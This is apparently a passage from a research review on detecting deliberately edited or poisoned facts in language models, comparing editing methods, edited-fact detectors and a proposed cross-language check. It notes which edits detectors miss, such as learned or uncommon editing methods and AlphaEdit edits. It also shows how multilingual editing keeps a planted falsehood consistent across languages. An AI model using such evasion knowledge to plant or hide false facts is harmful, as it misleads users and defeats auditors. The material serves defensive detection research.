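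Rowen first has the model answer the question, then rewrite it in six different ways and translate each version into Chinese. The model answers all twelve versions and judges whether the two answers in each pair mean the same. The score is the share of pairs that match:

$$
Z_{CL} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} C(P^j, P_T^j), \qquad k = 6
$$

Here P^j is the j-th English question with its answer, P_T^j is the Chinese version, and C is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If four of the six pairs match, the score is 0.67. A combined version of Rowen also runs the English questions through a second model, Qwen-Max, and adds a weighted score for how often the two models' answers agree.

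With gpt-3.5-turbo, the language comparison alone raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, from 48% to 57%. It also raised accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, from 61% to 74%. Comparing both languages and models brought the scores to 59% and 76%. Another method, which mainly compared answers to reworded English questions, reached at most 52% and 67%, so comparing languages and models probably catches some errors that rewording misses.

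The combined version was less impressive at recognising wrong answers. After Ding and colleagues tuned its settings, its detection accuracy was 59.0% on TruthfulQA and 73.0% on StrategyQA. Labelling every gpt-3.5-turbo answer wrong would have scored about 52% on TruthfulQA, and labelling every answer right would have scored about 61% on StrategyQA.

Rowen triggered a web search for 23% of the TruthfulQA questions and 20% of the StrategyQA ones. If the detection accuracy was measured on the same answers, about three-quarters of the answers Rowen flagged were wrong, but it missed around two-thirds of the wrong answers on TruthfulQA and more than half on StrategyQA.

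To someone looking for tampering, all of these flags would be false alarms, even those that correctly identified a mistake, because presumably nobody had planted false facts in gpt-3.5-turbo. At a rate of 20% or more, false alarms would far outnumber the flags caused by a handful of edits. Simple questions about capitals or birthplaces should cause fewer flags than these deliberately difficult ones, but the Llama 2 results suggest that the rate could still be high for English and Chinese.

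Rowen's six rewordings could help separate uncertainty from editing, though its scores don't compare the six English answers with one another. A model that is guessing will often change its answer when the English wording changes, whereas a successfully edited model should answer "Rome" nearly every time. A checker could therefore ignore facts for which the answers vary within a single language, and keep those for which the answers are consistent in English and in Chinese but differ between the two. This would remove many guesses, but a question about Boris Spassky could still cause a false alarm if the model always called him French in one language and Russian in the other.

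## Detectors of edited facts that have been tested

Researchers have already tried, on edited models, several alternatives to a cross-language test. The best catch nearly every ROME edit, but they all need the model's weights, internal states or output probabilities. Most also need training on known edits, and they can fail when the tamperer uses a different editing method.

### A classifier for edited facts

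*Has this Fact been Edited?* introduced the basic task of deciding whether an edited model's answer to a question comes from its original training or from a later edit. For each test, the researchers edited 1,000 facts in GPT-J or the smaller GPT2-XL. They made one edit at a time with ROME and MEND, and all 1,000 at once with MEMIT and MALMEN, a learned editor like MEND but designed for large batches. They kept only the edits that also worked on a reworded question, and gave the detector the rewordings because a checker wouldn't know the tamperer's exact prompt.

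For each question, they recorded the model's internal state at the last token and its 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They then trained AdaBoost, a standard algorithm that combines many simple decision trees, on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged facts that were really edited, with recall (R), the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged:

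$$
F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}
$$

If half the test facts are edited, guessing at random gives an F1 score of about 50%. Flagging every fact gives 67%, because recall is perfect and precision is 50%. The table shows the results for both kinds of input on the zsRE and CounterFact datasets.

| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
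| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% | 96.6% | 92.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 53.6% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% | 70.4% | 67.7% |

The classifier is very good at finding ROME edits and much worse at finding those made by learned editors. Three of the scores for MEND and MALMEN are below the 67% that flagging everything would achieve.

Using output probabilities alone sometimes worked better, raising F1 from 59% to 77% for MEND edits to GPT-J on CounterFact. But precision there was 63.5% and recall 96.1%, so if half the test facts were edited, the classifier also flagged about 55% of the unedited ones. Even the best result in the table implies a false alarm rate of about 1.4%. At that rate, someone checking 10,000 facts, ten of them edited, would get around 140 false alarms along with the ten real ones.

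### Why some edits are easier to find

ROME edits stand out because they make the model unusually confident in the edited answer. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) compared the probability of the original answer before an edit with the probability of the edited answer after it. In GPT-2 XL, the average was 0.045 before editing, 0.866 after a ROME edit and 0.614 after a MEMIT edit.

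Learned editors such as MEND and MALMEN leave a weaker signal for detectors. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, MEND raised GPT-J's confidence in unedited facts as well as edited ones, which made the two harder to distinguish. MALMEN changed the output probabilities least.

High confidence alone is weak evidence of an edit. GPT-2 XL was unsure about most of these facts before editing, but a larger model will already be confident about where the Eiffel Tower is. Confidence values also differ in scale between models. In Llama-3.2-3B, Holmov and colleagues measured a rise from about 0.00002 to 0.0002 after ROME edits. At either value, the model would hardly ever give the answer, so there may be a problem with the measurement.

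A checker with only a chat window could try to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. *Has this Fact been Edited?* mentions this possibility but doesn't test it. A few hundred samples might be enough to estimate the highest few probabilities, but the classifier uses 1,000 probabilities.

### Training on the right kind of edit

The classifier needs examples of known edits, which someone checking a suspicious model won't have, but they can make their own edits to a copy of the public base model and train the classifier on those. The researchers tested this by training on edits to the original GPT-J and GPT2-XL, then looking for edits in instruction-tuned versions of both models. The classifier did about as well as when the training and test edits were in the same model. For ROME edits to GPT2-XL on zsRE, F1 was 95%, compared with 96.6% in the same-model test. Around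 50 training examples were nearly as good as 300, so the checker would not need to make many edits.

The checker would still have to guess what kind of fact the tamperer changed. Training on one fact collection (zsRE or CounterFact) and testing on the other gave an F1 of 83% to 91% for ROME and 70% to 77% for MEMIT. For MALMEN, a classifier trained on zsRE scored only 25.9% on CounterFact in GPT-J and 6.8% in GPT2-XL, where it probably missed nearly all the edits. A classifier trained on CounterFact scored higher on zsRE, at 64% and 62%.

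All these tests assumed that the checker knew the editing method. In what they call a preliminary analysis, Mao and colleagues, whose benchmark covers malicious edits, also trained a classifier on GPT2-XL. It detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, but it needed separate training for each method and generalised poorly to methods outside its training data. If the finding holds more widely, a tamperer could avoid detection by modifying an existing method or using an uncommon one.

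The same classifier could find in-context IKE edits from output probabilities alone. A cross-lingual test would probably miss these edits, so the two methods could complement each other.

A larger gap is falsehoods taught through finetuning, which *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves to future work. Its results therefore don't show whether the classifier could detect falsehoods taught with the synthetic documents that Slocum and colleagues used.

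### Evidence that the old fact survives

A cross-lingual test works only if the original answer survives somewhere in the model. Holmov and colleagues tested whether an edit erases the old fact or only stops the model from giving it. They set some entries to zero in a weight matrix that ROME or MEMIT had changed. They chose the entries with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the matrix, trained on 3,000 edits from CounterFact. Training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the edited one, removed few weights and kept the model's output close to that of the unedited model.

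They then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on. The original answer overtook the edited one in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and method. The model's top prediction matched its prediction from before the edit in 60% to 78% of cases, compared with at most 14% without the mask. These results suggest that the edits have something in common, since a mask trained on some facts shouldn't recover others if every edit destroys its fact in a different way. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one layer.

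The researchers also tracked how support for each answer built up from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's support for the answer 35 times stronger than normal. Later attention layers, which gather information from earlier words, then gave this signal too much weight, and the mask removed most of this extra attention. The feed-forward parts of the later layers behaved much the same for edited and original facts. Keeping the mask in place during new ROME edits reduced their success rate from 98% to 38%.

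They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. This fits ROME's formula, which adds to the layer's old output without removing it. However, the test facts came from the same ten relation types as the training facts, so the mask may partly have learned to favour common answers.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, repeated the mask experiment with five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, which Holmov and colleagues had not tested. In 62% to 83% of cases, the model's top prediction returned to what it had been before the edit. They also recovered about 80% of the old predictions by changing only the model's input.

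But their method also raised the average share of correct answers from unedited models from 36% to 55%. A new answer that appears under such a method could therefore come from an unedited model that had trouble recalling the fact. Baser and colleagues also caution that getting an old answer back doesn't prove that the old knowledge is intact inside the model.

A checker who tried to detect edits by applying the mask and looking for answers that change would have a similar problem. In an unedited GPT-2 XL, the masks cut the share of correct answers from 22% to between 4% and 14%, so many answers changed even though there was no edit to reverse. Llama 3's overall accuracy stayed almost the same, although individual answers may still have changed.

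### What this means for asking in another language

The evidence for suppression suggests that "Paris" is still in the weights after the edit. If it is, a question that doesn't trigger the edit should recover it. A checker could plausibly do this by asking in Hindi, since only about 3% of the change made by an English ROME edit reached Hindi questions in experiments by Verma and colleagues.

The mask experiments used English questions, so they don't prove that the model could still answer "Paris" in Hindi. They suggest that it can still link the tower's English name to Paris once the edit is masked. To answer in Hindi, it must also link the Hindi name to Paris, which it may never have learned to do.

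Holmov and colleagues also had to change the weights to get the old answers back, and for 22% to 40% of the unseen edits, the model's original top prediction didn't return. Asking in Hindi leaves the edit in place, so it works only if the edit has little effect in that language. If the edit does affect the Hindi answer, as AlphaEdit's English edits to Gemma seem to, it will probably suppress the original answer there too.

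### Reading an edit from the weights

The classifier can find an edit only if the checker's list of questions includes one about the edited fact, and a language test would have the same limitation. A checker who never asks about the Eiffel Tower won't find that edit. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* by working only from the edited weights.

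Another method finetunes one layer of a model so that the model writes out the edited answer when an edited weight matrix is inserted. After training on 600 such matrices, this method recovered the edited answer for 91% to 99% of single ROME edits across four models. It also worked for over 99% of MEND edits, which the classifier often missed. For MEMIT edits, it recovered 91% in one model and 66% in another.

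The output would be only "Rome", without the fact it belongs to. A separate classifier predicted the relation, such as a person's birthplace, from the edited matrix. With 30 possible relations, it was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL and 27% for Llama 3.

Tracing was only 2% to 3% accurate on AlphaEdit edits. Youssef and colleagues think this is because AlphaEdit leaves the edited answer less prominent in the weights. Comparing answers across languages might be most useful for detecting these edits, at least in models like Llama, where English AlphaEdit edits had little effect on answers to Hindi or Chinese questions.

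They also reversed edits without any training by splitting the edited matrix into components and removing the strongest, where ROME edits tend to be concentrated. This restored the original next token for up to 94% of ROME edits in GPT2-XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. These results suggest that ROME edits, at least, are not hard to undo without the original model, contrary to how Mao and colleagues describe weight edits.

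Reversing AlphaEdit edits was harder. The best results were 81% in GPT2-XL, after removing 475 components, and 64% in Llama 3, after removing 2,162. A checker who didn't know the original answers would have trouble choosing how many components to remove.

Removing components might also show that someone has edited a model, without revealing which fact changed. The researchers removed up to 15 components and recorded how the model continued unrelated passages from Wikipedia. GPT-J gave an average of 2.5 different continuations per passage if the matrix had been edited, and 1.4 if it hadn't. For Llama 3, the averages were closer, at 1.8 and 1.4.

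In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) detected edited or deliberately removed facts by re-encoding the same question, with an average F1 of 84.2%. The method used the model's internals but no reference model or extra training.

### How the methods compare

The results in the table come from different models and measures, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The last row covers cross-language questioning. Rowen uses a version of it to look for ordinary mistakes, but nobody appears to have tested it as a detector of edited facts.

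| Method | Access needed | Training needed | Editors covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited-fact classifier (*Has this Fact been Edited?*) | Output probabilities, internal states or both | About 50 to 126 labelled facts, with the editing method known | ROME, MEMIT, MEND, MALMEN | F1 of 54% to 98% with both inputs, but as low as 7% on a different fact collection |
| Similar classifier (Mao and colleagues) | Output probabilities for in-context edits; also internal states for weight edits | Separate training for each editing method | ROME, MEMIT, IKE | High accuracy on known methods, poor on unseen ones |
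| Shared mask (Holmov and colleagues) | Weights | 3,000 known edits | ROME, MEMIT; later AlphaEdit and three others | Original top prediction restored for 60% to 78% of unseen edits; not tested as a detector |
| Tracing the edited answer (Youssef and colleagues) | Weights | 600 edited matrices | ROME and a variant, MEND, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | 91% to 99% for ROME, 2% to 3% for AlphaEdit |
| Reversal by removing components (Youssef and colleagues) | Weights | None | ROME and a variant, MEND, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | Original next token restored for 63% to 94% of ROME edits at best |
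| Re-encoding the question (Baser and colleagues) | Weights and internal states | None | Five locate-then-edit methods and one for removing facts | Average F1 of 84.2% |
| Cross-language questioning | Needs only a chat window | None | Unknown | Untested |

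## Editing methods that change a fact in every language

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit leave mismatches between languages partly because their developers built them with English in mind. Several newer methods aim to change a fact in every language. They greatly reduce these mismatches, but in published tests the edited answer still appears less often in some languages than in others.

A checker's results depend on where the editing method keeps the new fact. If the fact is in the weights, anyone who downloads the model gets the edited answer. Other methods keep the fact in a separate store, so the edited answer appears only when software finds the edit and adds it to the prompt.

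### Writing the fact into the weights in each language

Hu and colleagues entered each fact in Chinese and English in a single pass. Developers who keep correcting a model have a harder problem, because each new batch of edits can undo the earlier ones. In *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured this by making 2,400 edits to Llama3-8B in six languages, 100 at a time. Afterwards, the model scored below 1% on the edited facts with ROME and below 2% with MEMIT. The unedited model scored 31%, so both methods had badly damaged it.

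Their own method, LangEdit, is a modified version of AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit calculates its permitted directions once, before editing begins. LangEdit recalculates them before each batch so that they also avoid the directions earlier edits used. If Chinese edits follow English ones, for example, the Chinese edits avoid the directions the English ones used.

1. LangEdit gathers the keys it has to protect, which are those of the Wikipedia facts that AlphaEdit also uses and those of the English edits. It combines them into a matrix that records how much they use each direction.
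2. It breaks this matrix down into separate directions and keeps the ones that the protected keys use little or not at all. If these directions are the columns of U′, the projection matrix is P = U′U′⊤. Multiplying a protected key by P gives roughly zero.
3. It calculates the Chinese update with AlphaEdit's formula and the new P.

Multiplying this update by a protected key also gives roughly zero, so the Chinese batch should not change the answer to an English question about the Eiffel Tower.

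The projection protects the English edit but does not transfer it to Chinese, so LangEdit users still have to write out the fact in every language where they want to change it.

After edits in all six languages, Llama3-8B scored 82.5% with LangEdit and 80.3% with AlphaEdit. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 94% with either method. On a second set of facts, in English and Chinese only, LangEdit scored 73% with Llama and 83% with Qwen. Sun and colleagues also compared LangEdit with AlphaEdit edits made in one language at a time, and they list English, German, Dutch and French as languages in which LangEdit did better. LangEdit probably lags in Spanish and Chinese, since they aren't on the list.

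The researchers also tested Llama3-8B in languages that the edits had not used, with French and Spanish in one test and English, German and Dutch in another. The edited model scored 56% to 59%, while the unedited model scored 30% to 32%. If an edit that fails to transfer leaves the score unchanged, roughly 35% to 41% of edits transferred. By the same calculation, about 75% succeeded in the main test, where the model had edits in every test language.

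A checker could therefore still expect many mismatches in a language the editor left out. All five languages in the transfer test use the Latin alphabet, which generally favours transfer. Sun and colleagues credit LangEdit with the transfer, but they didn't run the same test on AlphaEdit, so it's unclear whether LangEdit's new projection contributed anything.

Llama3-8B scored 31% on the set of edits before it was edited. The flat cross-lingual scores in CLM-Bench also suggested that the model can score well above zero without being edited.

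Two methods from 2024, LU-LAFNs and MEMLA, try to use what the languages have in common. LU-LAFNs changes "language-agnostic" neurons, which help recall a fact in any language. MEMLA adds a small trainable change to the weights and uses a mask to confine it to selected neurons. In principle, changing shared neurons could leave no mismatch between languages, but only for facts that the model recalls through shared neurons. Ifergan and colleagues' results suggest that many facts aren't recalled this way when the languages use different scripts.

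Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *CLICKER* that cross-lingual methods that change the weights, including LU-LAFNs, are prone to making the model collapse as edits accumulate. They also tested WISE, a newer weight-based method not designed for cross-lingual use. After they used WISE to edit Qwen2.5-7B in English, the model gave the exact edited answer only 23% of the time in German and French and 26% in Chinese.

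### Training a model to apply edits in other languages

X-KDE, the method in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, trains the model in the general skill of reading a new fact in one language and using it to answer a question in another. The training has two stages.

In the first, the model sees a new fact in English, such as "Who directed *The Mentor*? Jean-Luc Godard", followed by a question in Chinese. If the question depends on the new fact, the model should give the edited answer in Chinese; otherwise, it should answer as it would without the new fact. The examples also include English questions, facts stated in Chinese and questions with no new fact attached.

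After this stage, the model sometimes answers in the wrong language or merely spells out the sound of an English name. The second stage deals with these errors. The researchers have the model write several answers, and a translation model scores how well each one matches the correct answer in the test language. They then use ORPO, a form of preference training, to make the correct answer, y_w, more likely than a flawed one, y_l. It adds this term to the first stage's loss:

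$$
L_{OR} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)} \right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}
$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 and the flawed one 0.2, their odds are 1.5 and 0.25, and the term is about 0.15. If the probabilities are swapped, the term rises to about 1.95, so training pushes the model towards the correct answer.

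For English edits to Llama2-7b-chat, the first stage raised the average over all measures from 62 to 88, and the second stage raised it to 91.

The main comparison is with LTE (Learning to Edit), an earlier method that also trains a model to use new facts supplied with the question. The table gives F1 reliability scores for single edits to Llama2-7b-chat. The gap is how many points X-KDE's score falls below its score in the edit language, which was almost 100 for both English and Chinese.

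| Test language | English edits, LTE → X-KDE | Gap left | Chinese edits, LTE → X-KDE | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0 → 99.9 | – | 65.4 → 94.6 | 5.4 |
| Chinese | 76.9 → 93.1 | 6.9 | 99.8 → 100.0 | – |
| Czech | 84.3 → 92.8 | 7.2 | 64.7 → 84.4 | 15.6 |
| Turkish | 78.9 → 91.2 | 8.7 | 58.2 → 78.7 | 21.3 |
| Portuguese | 77.4 → 89.9 | 10.1 | 61.2 → 83.4 | 16.6 |
| Thai | 62.0 → 89.7 | 10.3 | 55.7 → 83.1 | 16.9 |
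| Russian | 72.0 → 89.3 | 10.6 | 63.1 → 82.6 | 17.4 |
| Dutch | 80.6 → 88.9 | 11.0 | 62.9 → 81.1 | 18.9 |
| Vietnamese | 81.9 → 87.6 | 12.4 | 67.0 → 81.5 | 18.5 |
| French | 79.1 → 87.5 | 12.4 | 60.9 → 81.2 | 18.8 |
| German | 81.7 → 87.4 | 12.5 | 62.1 → 83.1 | 16.9 |
| Spanish | 77.7 → 85.7 | 14.2 | 61.1 → 80.3 | 19.7 |

Thai gained the most from English edits, at almost 28 points, and Vietnamese the least, at under 6. After English edits, Chinese does best and Spanish, German and French are among the worst, so the languages that lag are no longer the ones with unfamiliar scripts. Chinese has an advantage because the training used only English and Chinese, but this doesn't explain why Thai does better than Spanish.

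Because F1 gives partial credit, the gaps understate how many edits failed. If a failed edit typically scores about 40, as the finetuning baseline did in Spanish, X-KDE's score of 86 means nearly a quarter of its edits failed in Spanish.

The gap between languages is larger on questions that depend on the edited fact, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in. After English edits, X-KDE scored 76 on such questions in English, 55 in Spanish and 49 in Turkish. A checker who asked only the direct question would miss this inconsistency. The finetuning baseline scored 41 in Turkish, so the edits may account for little of X-KDE's 49. Across all twelve languages, X-KDE averaged 61 on these questions, slightly below LTE's 62.

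Although X-KDE trains the weights, it keeps the edited facts outside them. The paper groups it with methods that use an external memory, and describes the first stage as teaching the model to edit through its prompt. A copy of the trained weights without that memory should still give the original answer in every language. X-KDE's high scores are therefore weak evidence of what someone could achieve by uploading a tampered model for others to download, and are more relevant to a service whose operator controls the prompt.

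### Finding a stored edit for a question in another language

Retrieval methods can leave the language model unchanged. A smaller model, called an encoder, converts each stored edit and each incoming question into a list of numbers. The software finds the edit whose numbers are most similar to the question's and uses it only if the similarity is above a threshold. For this to work across languages, the encoder must give a Chinese question about the Eiffel Tower nearly the same numbers as the English edit.

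*Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing* (Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system, CLEVER-CKE, for questions that take several steps to answer. One example question is about the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen, and a stored edit in German changes his citizenship to Canadian. The language model splits the question into smaller ones and first identifies the husband as Jared Kushner. The system then retrieves the German sentence about his citizenship. The model extracts "Canada" from it in English and supplies the capital, "Ottawa", from its own knowledge.

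An earlier system often chose edits that merely shared words with the question. For example, it retrieved an edit about the head of state of Mongolia for a question about the head of state of the USA. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore trained their encoder on near misses, which they made by replacing the subject or object of an edit.

In the tests, the questions were always in English and only the language of the edits varied. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 reached the correct final answer when the store held 3,000 or 100 edited facts.

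| Edit language | 3,000 facts stored | 100 facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| English | 33.1% | 54.8% |
| German | 24.3% | 39.2% |
| Swahili | 22.0% | 37.9% |
| Spanish | 19.1% | 31.6% |
| Russian | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Chinese | 12.3% | 19.2% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 16.8% |
| Hindi | 10.5% | 17.3% |

Even the English scores are low, because the model must get every step right and some questions involve up to four edits. Hindi, Bengali and Chinese score lowest. Swahili scores higher than Chinese despite having far less text, perhaps because it uses the Latin alphabet.

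Khandelwal and colleagues examined 30 answers for English edits and 30 for Hindi edits. The system had retrieved the wrong fact in about 8% of the English cases and 43% of the Hindi ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from failing to retrieve the edit.

CLICKER, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, handles single-step questions and varies both the edit language and the test language. Its encoder learns from triplets, each consisting of a question q, a match p that it should prefer and a worse match n. The loss for one triplet is

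$$
L = \max\{0,\; d(q,p) - d(q,n) + 0.1\}
$$

where d is the distance between two encodings. The loss is zero once the worse match is at least 0.1 further away than the better one. One of the possible matches is an empty entry, which teaches the encoder that some questions have no relevant edit.

If the best match passes the threshold, CLICKER puts the edit into the prompt with 16 worked examples in both languages. A final prompt instructs the model to answer in the language of the question. This step helped most with English questions about Chinese edits, where it raised reliability from 77.5% to 82.5%.

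For English edits, CLICKER produced the exact edited answer at these rates:

- with Qwen2.5-7B, 93% in Chinese, 86% in German, 81.5% in French and 77.5% in Japanese;
- with GPT-4o-mini, 96.5% in Chinese, 98.5% in German, 95% in French and 88% in Japanese.

Japanese lagged with both models. When the researchers reworded the questions, Qwen's score in French fell to 69.5%. The gap also depends on which facts are used. With a different set, Qwen scored 63% in German and 55% in French on the original wording.

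If the system fails to find the edit, it passes the question to an unedited model, which will answer "Paris" if it knows the fact in that language. That would give a checker very clear evidence of tampering, but it seems to be rare in CLICKER. With 900 stored edits, the encoder found the right one for 97% of relevant questions, although Jiang and colleagues don't break this down by language. Most of the failures in Japanese probably happened after the system had found the edit, for example because the model phrased the answer differently, and those replies don't necessarily contain the original answer.

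The threshold strongly affects how often CLICKER misses an edit. For English edits and Chinese questions, the researchers chose a threshold of 0.60, which gave 93% reliability and left 98% of unrelated answers correct. Raising it to 0.75 lowered reliability to 78.5%, so about another 15% of the edited facts would show up as mismatches. Lowering it to 0.45 didn't improve reliability, and it cut the score on unrelated questions to 81%.

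### Changes to unrelated answers

Even when an edit produces matching answers in every language, it may affect the model's answers to other questions. LangEdit seems to do little damage of this kind. After 2,400 edits, Llama3-8B scored 31.9% on unrelated questions, the same as before. On a set of general language tests, LangEdit lowered its average from 69.3 to 66.2, while AlphaEdit lowered it to 60.6. In Qwen2.5-7B, LangEdit raised the average slightly.

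The steady score on unrelated questions doesn't establish that the edit left those answers unchanged. Sun and colleagues define the score as the share of questions on which the edited model still gives the original model's answer. By that definition the unedited model should score 100%, but it doesn't, so they must have compared the answers with a fixed list. The average could stay at 31.9% even if many individual answers changed, and a checker would look for those changes.

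How someone combines the languages also matters. In another experiment, the researchers calculated a separate AlphaEdit update for each language and added the updates together. Llama's score on unrelated questions fell to 11%, and its average on the general tests fell to 14.5. Anyone using the model, even in a single language, would notice this damage.

X-KDE changes more unrelated answers than the weight-based methods in its own comparison. After English edits, its locality score was 93 in English but 77 in Dutch and 73 in Turkish, while MEMIT scored at least 98 in every language. X-KDE's training also raised Llama's score on a Chinese test of common sense from 5 to 45 and lowered its score on the English version from 64 to 59. Ordinary training on Chinese text could have a similar effect on these two test scores, so the changes in them aren't good evidence of tampering.

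Retrieval systems can leave a more specific trace, because they sometimes apply an edit to the wrong question. Jiang and colleagues tested for this with questions that closely resemble the edited one. For instance, if a stored edit makes Indonesian the official language of the United Nations, the system should still give the normal answer when asked about South Africa's official languages. With 900 edits stored, CLICKER's encoder wrongly accepted an edit for 8% of such questions, compared with 60% for the encoder from ReMaKE, an earlier system. A checker who asked several similar questions in one language might notice the same odd answer recurring.

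### Why the same consistency helps users and hides tampering

Developers have good reason to want these methods, because someone who asks in Hindi about a new prime minister or a withdrawn drug should get the same correct answer as someone who asks in English. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that news can also break first in a language other than English. Their results suggest that the need is greatest when an edit has to carry over from another language into English, since Hindi edits were the least likely to produce correct answers to English questions.

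Wider use of these methods would also remove some false alarms, because fewer of the remaining mismatches would come from honest updates.

But nothing in the methods distinguishes a correction from a falsehood. Most of the experiments used false facts, so high scores mean that the models gave the same false answer in several languages. This would mislead ordinary users as well as checkers. A user who doubted an answer in English and asked again in French might take the second reply as independent confirmation.

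The remaining mismatches may also be harder to interpret. In the retrieval experiments, they were most common in languages such as Hindi, Bengali and Japanese, where the model may never have learned the answer.

The retrieval systems CLEVER-CKE and CLICKER store their edits as ordinary sentences, so anyone with access to the store can read the full list of changed facts. An inspector with that access might not need to compare languages. Users with only a chat window would have to rely on the few questions for which the system fails to find the edit.

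## How well a cross-language test for tampering could work

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether disagreement between languages reveals edited or poisoned facts. Any estimate of how well this would work has to combine rates that researchers measured separately, often on different models. At those rates, a scan of thousands of facts would flag hundreds of unedited facts for every edited one. The test looks more useful for checking a single fact that someone already suspects.

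The closest published work uses agreement between languages to look for another kind of altered training, in which a developer trains a model on the questions of a test. To imitate this, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, finetuned four small models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They then measured how often each model chose the same answer in English, Arabic and French. The models did so 9% to 27% of the time without training on the Arabic questions, and 31% to 80% of the time when the training included half of them.

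This training increased agreement between languages, whereas an English edit should reduce it. Some of the increase may come from the extra finetuning, since the models trained on more Arabic questions also trained for longer. But a falsehood taught through finetuning might also increase agreement. If a model normally gives different answers about obscure facts in different languages, perfect agreement on one of them could be a sign of tampering.

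### A procedure for checking one fact

Suppose a checker with only a chat window wants to know whether someone has edited the location of the Eiffel Tower.

1. Write the question in three different ways, without suggesting an answer. Ifergan and colleagues found that every model they tested did better on some wordings than others, even within one language.
2. Translate each wording into four other languages that the model handles well, including at least two with different scripts. Translate the questions back to catch errors.
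3. Ask each version ten times, starting a new conversation each time.
4. Group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "in Paris, France" count as the same answer in any language.
5. For each language, record the most common answer and the share of replies that give it. This share shows how steady the answer is.
6. If the answers are steady but conflict, note which language stands apart and look up the fact.

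The last two steps record which language disagrees and how firmly, which the single score in Ding and colleagues' Rowen system doesn't show.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) used ten repetitions in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, a study of five models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Turning off the model's randomness and asking only once can create a false pattern. Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, an organisation with a Wikipedia page only in Hindi, was established. The correct year is 1992. At the default setting, the answers varied but averaged 1991.7. With randomness off, the model answered 1986 every time, which a checker could mistake for a planted answer.

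The full procedure takes 150 questions per fact, or 1.5 million for 10,000 facts. Asking each question once in two languages, and running the full procedure only where the answers differ, would take fewer questions but miss some edits.

### How many flagged facts would be edited

Let p be the share of facts that someone has edited, s the share of edited facts that show a mismatch, and f the false alarm rate. The probability that a flagged fact is an edited one is

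$$
P(\text{edited} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}
$$

Suppose a tamperer has edited 10 of 10,000 facts, and 60% of edited facts and 20% of unedited ones show a mismatch. The test flags 6 edited facts and 1,998 unedited ones. Only 0.3% of the 2,004 flagged facts are edited, and the test misses four of the ten edits. It still cuts the number of facts to look up by about 80%. For half of the flagged facts to be edited, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.06%, or six false alarms in the whole scan.

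A reference model could help, because the checker could ignore any mismatch that also appears in it. If this cut the false alarm rate to 1%, again an assumption, the test would flag about 106 facts, of which 6 (5.7%) would be edited. With an exact unedited copy, the checker would not need to compare languages at all, but with a related model, such as the public base model of a finetune, they still would. They could then look for facts on which the languages agree in the base model but disagree in the finetune.

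Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *KBF* how to calibrate a comparison with a reference model. They check whether a reseller is serving the model it advertises by asking questions at the limit of that model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers are repeatable. They set the threshold for suspicion by measuring how much the reference model's own answers vary. The method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no alarms on 16 unchanged models. With only 16 unchanged models, however, a true false alarm rate as high as 17% would still produce no alarms about one time in twenty. Replacing a whole model also changes many answers, while an edit may change only one, so the detection rate would probably be lower for edits.

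A mismatch is more likely to indicate tampering if the checker already has a reason to suspect the fact. With the same assumed rates of 60% and 20%, a mismatch raises a 10% probability of tampering to 25%, and matching answers lower it to about 5%. The initial suspicion could come from a user's complaint or from the model's weights. Youssef and colleagues note that recovering the edited answer from the weights greatly narrows the search for the edited fact. If their method produced "Rome", a checker could test facts whose answers a tamperer might have changed to "Rome".

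### Replacing the assumptions with measurements

The assumed false alarm rate of 20% is realistic for difficult questions. Piratla and colleagues used ECLeKTic, a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. GPT-5 answered 64.6% correctly in the language of the page, 58.6% in other languages, and 50.9% in both. Its answers therefore mismatched on at least 21.4% of questions (13.7% right only in the original language and 7.7% only in the other). The same calculation gives 18% to 29% for the five models. The true mismatch rates are higher, because two wrong answers can also differ. Well-known facts should cause fewer mismatches.

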